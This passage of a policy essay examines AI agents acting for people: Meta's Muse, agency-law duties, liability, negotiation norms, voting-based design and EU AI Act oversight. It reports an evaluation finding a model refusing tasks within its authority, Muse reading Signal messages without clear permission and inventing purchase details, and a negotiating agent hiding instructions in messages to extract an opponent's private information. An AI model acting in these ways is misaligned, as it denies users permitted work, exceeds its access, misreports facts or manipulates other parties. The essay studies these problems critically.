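Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for their users and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. They make three demands:

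- **Public access to computing power and models.** Few people will build their own agents, so small companies would have to do it for them. These companies need capable models that a rival can't take away, and Kapoor and colleagues want governments to help provide them.
- **Open standards.** Agents from different makers need a common way to communicate, and credentials that link each agent to someone who can be held to account. Clearinghouses, similar to the systems behind card payments, would check deals for fraud and collusion.
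- **Market regulation.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking outside agents and make sure that users could take their data to a competitor.

The third demand matters most for group decisions, because a user's own agent is useless on a platform that won't admit it. But admission gives users no power over the rules. Habermolt already accepts agents that people run elsewhere, but still decides how to count their rankings.

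### Muse

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it is available only to adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the agent can fill in forms, book travel, negotiate and work towards goals such as "selling a car for more". Most of Muse is free, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month.

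Each user's Muse agent runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud. A second program, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse is supposed to ask before sending an email or buying something, and it keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. Users choose which services it can reach, and they can tell it to forget things.

Meta also promises not to share conversations with its advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, calls this "a policy rather than a property of the system", because Meta could change it. The company plans a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds. That would prevent Meta from reading the data, but Meta could still train the agent to favour some shops over others. Muse is a platform agent in the sense that Meta controls it, but nobody has yet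 published a test of whether it puts Meta's interests ahead of its users'.

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees who used the agent. One man's regular fishing weather report from Muse one day included the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with the agent and feared the accounts were someone else's. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she didn't recall giving the agent access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default.

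Muse also made up information about purchases, so it may have invented the bank balances rather than leaked them. The Signal reminder is a clearer failure of authorisation. Asking the user before sending an email doesn't help if the agent is already reading messages the user thought were private. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation into Muse by several states.

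### Will people want anything else?

Kapoor and colleagues consider the objection that most people will take the agent they are offered. Platforms have more data, engineers and computing power, and hundreds of millions of people already use their chatbots even though alternatives exist. The popularity of Meta's agent Muse supports the objection. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reports that it reached the top of the App Store, and Reuters reports more than 10 million downloads in about ten weeks.

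Those downloads don't show that people prefer an agent owned by a platform. Users can message Muse inside WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, and a small company can't put its agent in front of that many people. Regulation could narrow that advantage. But Kapoor and colleagues concede that the makers of advocates would face the same temptation to profit from their users, that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. They reply that agents can fall between the two kinds, and that moving closer to advocates would help. This is reasonable, but it means many people will keep using platform agents, and the law will have to protect them too.

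User-owned agents could strengthen democracy. A tenants' group with two volunteers could have an agent read every planning notice, ask thousands of members what they think and object in time. Such agents could also help people act together against a company that none of them could challenge alone.

Even a perfectly loyal agent can't do everything for a citizen, though. Someone whose neighbours have always left her out of meetings gains something from being invited and heard that an agent can't receive for her. People who lose a vote also have more reason to accept the result if they can see how it came about. That is much harder with a neural network than with a show of hands, because hardly anyone could follow how the network reached its answer, even if its maker published every number in it. Agents are therefore easier to justify for informing and organising citizens than for making the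 final decision.

Perfectly obedient agents would also be dangerous inside a government. Officials who refuse unlawful orders limit what a leader can do, and agents that always complied would remove that limit.

### What a human agent owes a client

The law already limits obedience in this way, because a human agent has to follow an instruction only if it is lawful. The standard US summary of an agent's duties is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. The main duties would carry over to software as follows.

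| Duty of a human agent | What it would mean for an AI representative | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Keep to limits on money, topics and time | Code can check a price more easily than a topic |
| Be loyal: make no secret profit and don't act for the other side | Take no hidden commissions, and disclose it if the same company serves both sides | The duty has to bind the company, because the program earns nothing |
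| Keep confidences | Don't reveal the most its user would pay | A single careless sentence can break it |
| Act with care and skill | Meet a standard of competence before acting for anyone | Nobody has agreed on the standard |
| Keep the client informed and account for money | Give a true account of offers, deals and votes | The agent may write the account itself |

Under the Restatement, a computer program is a tool that somebody uses and can't be a legal agent. The duties in the table therefore don't apply to Muse itself, and they would apply to Meta only if a law, a court or a contract imposed them. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the American privacy group EPIC, warns that the word "agent" may mislead users into thinking the software has some duty to work in their best interest.

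Researchers have begun to test whether agents meet these duties. In Liu's *Faithful Delegates?*, nearly half the agreements that language models reached broke at least one duty. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* uses 47 scenarios and found that a model refused tasks within its authority because it doubted it had permission. The duty to stay within limits can conflict with the duty to get the job done, so a test that only penalises agents for exceeding their authority will favour agents that do very little.

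### Who pays for a mistake

If an agent mistakenly buys its user a second snowboard, she will probably have to pay for it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The act lets someone undo a mistake she made while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. That helps a shopper who types 10 instead of 1, but it's unclear whether it helps someone whose own agent made the mistake.

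Businesses are in a similar position. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had misinformed him about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Holding the airline responsible protected the customer, but the same reasoning could make a private person pay for the mistakes of software that acts for her.

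She might then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. The new European Union rules on defective products, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They allow claims for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as getting a bad price. The seller of the broken bike in Project Deal would get nothing under these rules, even if she found out about the $65.

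A duty of loyalty would help in some of these cases. When a human agent takes a secret commission, the client can generally claim the commission without proving that she got a worse deal. The same rule for AI agents would be useful to people who can't tell how well an agent has bargained for them. Money is a poor remedy for a misreported vote, however, because the resident wants the vote corrected, and it is hard to put a price on a vote.

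### Serving a client without crushing the other side

Anthropic has been asking law firms how its agents should represent people in negotiations, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of an October *Financial Times* report. The company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. The agents might haggle over goods, settle disputes with customer service or seek a better salary. Anthropic declined to comment on the report.

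One idea is for the user to sign a document, like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

Lawyers are a useful model, but they owe the other side less than Anthropic seems to want from an agent. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to lie to the other side about important facts. They generally allow her to bluff about the lowest offer her client would accept, and they don't require her to ensure that the deal is fair to the other side. An agent that held back to be fair would be following its maker's policy, and its user might get a worse deal as a result. The signed document would be a good place to tell the user about that policy.

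Agents that show restraint may do almost as well for their users as ruthless ones. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, half of the 201 participants had agents that were told to be ruthless. The other agents were told to make sure that everyone got a book they liked, not just their own participant. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and switching from the company's cheapest model to a stronger one made about six times as much difference. Trading books is an easy test of restraint because people have different tastes and a swap can please both sides, whereas in a salary dispute every dollar for one side comes from the other.

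Colliander also describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations over things like jobs and rental contracts. Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. This is consistent with Project Swap, because an agent can be warm and still give nothing away. One agent in the study hid instructions in its messages to try to trick its opponent into revealing private information. Most people would want a rule against this tactic even if it worked.

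Project Swap compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass exams and seek the best available price for their clients. It suggests that AI agents may need a similar certificate, as well as a test of whether the agent has understood the person it represents. The second test would be valuable because an agent can negotiate well and still pursue the wrong thing.

A law firm can't normally act for both sides of a negotiation, but an AI company may be unable to avoid doing so. If millions of people use Claude, it will often bargain with itself, and Anthropic will have written the rules for both agents. A company in that position looks less like a lawyer than like the go-betweens that Kapoor and colleagues criticise. It could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing its rules and keeping each client's information separate, but it would still decide how hard each side may bargain.

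### Putting the design to a vote

The people affected could make some of those decisions themselves. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) matches each step of building an AI system to a method from social choice theory.

| Step | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a use | Which standards the system must meet before anyone relies on it | Elect a set of measures, then take the median of people's proposed thresholds |
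| Choosing data | What mix of sources to use and what to leave out | Portioning, which divides a whole into shares according to people's ratings or approvals |
| Labelling examples | Which label to use when labellers disagree | Vote for one label, or give each label a share |
| Choosing a type of model | How to trade accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation | Vote among workable designs, or let groups veto some |
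| Setting values | Which written principles the system should follow | Elect a set of principles |
| Adjusting it in use | Which sources it may consult and which principles apply | Settle general rules in advance, by portioning or approval |

The median protects against people who exaggerate. Suppose five users vote on the highest share of people an agent may misrepresent, and propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10%. The median is 3% and the average is 4.2%. If the last user proposes 50% instead, the average jumps to 12.2%, but the median stays at 3%.

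Electing a set of principles can protect minorities if the method is proportional. If 60 of 100 users approve the same ten principles and the other 40 approve ten different ones, choosing the ten with the most votes gives the majority all ten. A proportional method would give the majority six and the minority four. But principles can't argue and compromise as committee members can. If one winning principle required agents to leave out hedges and another required them to keep every hedge, someone would still have to decide which took priority.

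Bachmann and colleagues also propose a way to test a finished system. They write it as

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is the question put to the system, each P is what one person has said she wants, and Y is the output. Researchers could then check whether f has the properties they would want in a voting rule. One such property is anonymity, or treating everyone's preferences alike. A system that ignored everybody would pass, so it can't be the only test.

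A better one is participation, which requires that nobody gets a result she likes less because she stated her preferences. Researchers could run the system with and without each person's input and count the violations. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and enough voters, participation can fail under any rule that always elects the option that beats all the others head to head, when there is one. Habermolt uses such a rule, the Schulze method, so it cannot rule out failures. Bachmann and colleagues accept that no real system will be perfect and suggest measuring how often it fails.

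The test has a weakness when outputs are long texts. Nobody can compare thousands of possible statements, so Bachmann and colleagues expect a model to predict, from a resident's stated preferences, which of two outputs she would prefer. If that model makes the same mistake about her preferences as her agent does, the system could pass the test while she loses out.

They leave several problems open. They don't specify who counts as affected or how much weight each group should get, and they note that non-experts need a way to take part in technical decisions. They know of no method that chooses measures and thresholds together and guarantees fairness. They also point out that developers can easily dismiss public opinion by saying that a design has to work. In their model the developer isn't one of the voters, because it ultimately decides what f is. A company could therefore hold all these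 votes and ignore the results unless a law or contract required it to follow them.

### The human overseer in Article 14

The European Union's AI Act does bind companies. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person doing this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
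- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

That list is demanding and reflects much of what researchers have learned about routine approval. The Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied the duty to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date, which is still a year away.

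Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must appoint an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the overseer to be one of the people the system represents, or to consult them.

### Which agents count as high-risk

Annex III lists the high-risk uses, in areas such as hiring, education, policing, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Most AI representatives would fall outside this list.

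| What the agent does | Does Annex III cover it? |
|---|---|
| Votes on company shares or crypto tokens | Very probably not, as the relevant entry concerns elections and referendums |
| Persuades people how to vote in a public election | Yes, if its maker intends it to influence their votes |
| Joins a public consultation or online discussion | Probably not, unless its purpose is to sway a referendum |
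| Buys goods or picks an energy tariff | No |
| Decides pay or conditions for an employer | Yes, in most cases |
| Bargains over pay for an employee | Unclear, since the entry seems to be aimed at employers' systems |

Proxy IQ and Habermolt would therefore very probably fall outside Article 14, however many votes or opinions they handled. The Act exempts some systems within the listed areas if they do only minor or preparatory work, but never if they profile people. An AI representative that predicted its user's preferences would almost certainly be profiling her, so if its task were in a listed area, it couldn't use this exemption.

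It makes sense to keep the list short, because requiring a trained overseer for every shopping agent would be expensive and would mostly prevent minor purchasing mistakes. But the list sorts systems by subject, not by how many people they represent, so the same rules apply to one agent that misreads its user in a consultation and to a hundred thousand agents that share the same fault.

### An overseer for somebody else

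Suppose the resident's employer uses an agent to decide pay, and that agent negotiates with one she pays for herself. The employer's agent is high-risk, so the employer appoints a personnel manager to oversee it. The employer has complied with Article 14, because the manager understands the system, knows that people can rely on it too much and can reverse any offer.

The resident can't stop the employer's agent or reverse its decision. She does gain something from the manager's oversight, because the manager is supposed to protect people's fundamental rights, including hers. If the agent began to offer women less, the manager ought to notice and intervene. But the manager works for the other side of the negotiation and has no duty to find out what the resident wants.

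The Act doesn't cover her own agent any better. Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose isn't a deployer under the Act. So even if her agent counted as high-risk, Article 26 wouldn't require her to appoint an overseer or give her the right to be one. She would depend on the controls its maker chose to give her.

Other articles give people affected by a high-risk system some rights. An organisation that uses one to make decisions about people has to tell them so, and they can ask it to explain the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. These rights make the organisation more answerable but don't allow people to correct anything.

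If each person alone oversaw her own agent, nobody would notice errors that run in one direction across the group, like those in Fell's energy study. A better rule would require someone to monitor the results for the whole group. It would also give each person the power to stop her own agent and correct what it had done in her name before the decision took effect.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to giving her that power. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or her consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency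 SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having a person sign off at the end.

The human who intervenes would again work for the organisation, but the resident would at least have a right to be heard. She might be able to use that right if a platform's software closed her account and discarded her vote on a matter that seriously affected her. It would be much harder to use against a street closure, even if software had written her opinion, ranked the statements and counted the votes, because the closure applies to the whole town rather than to her in particular.
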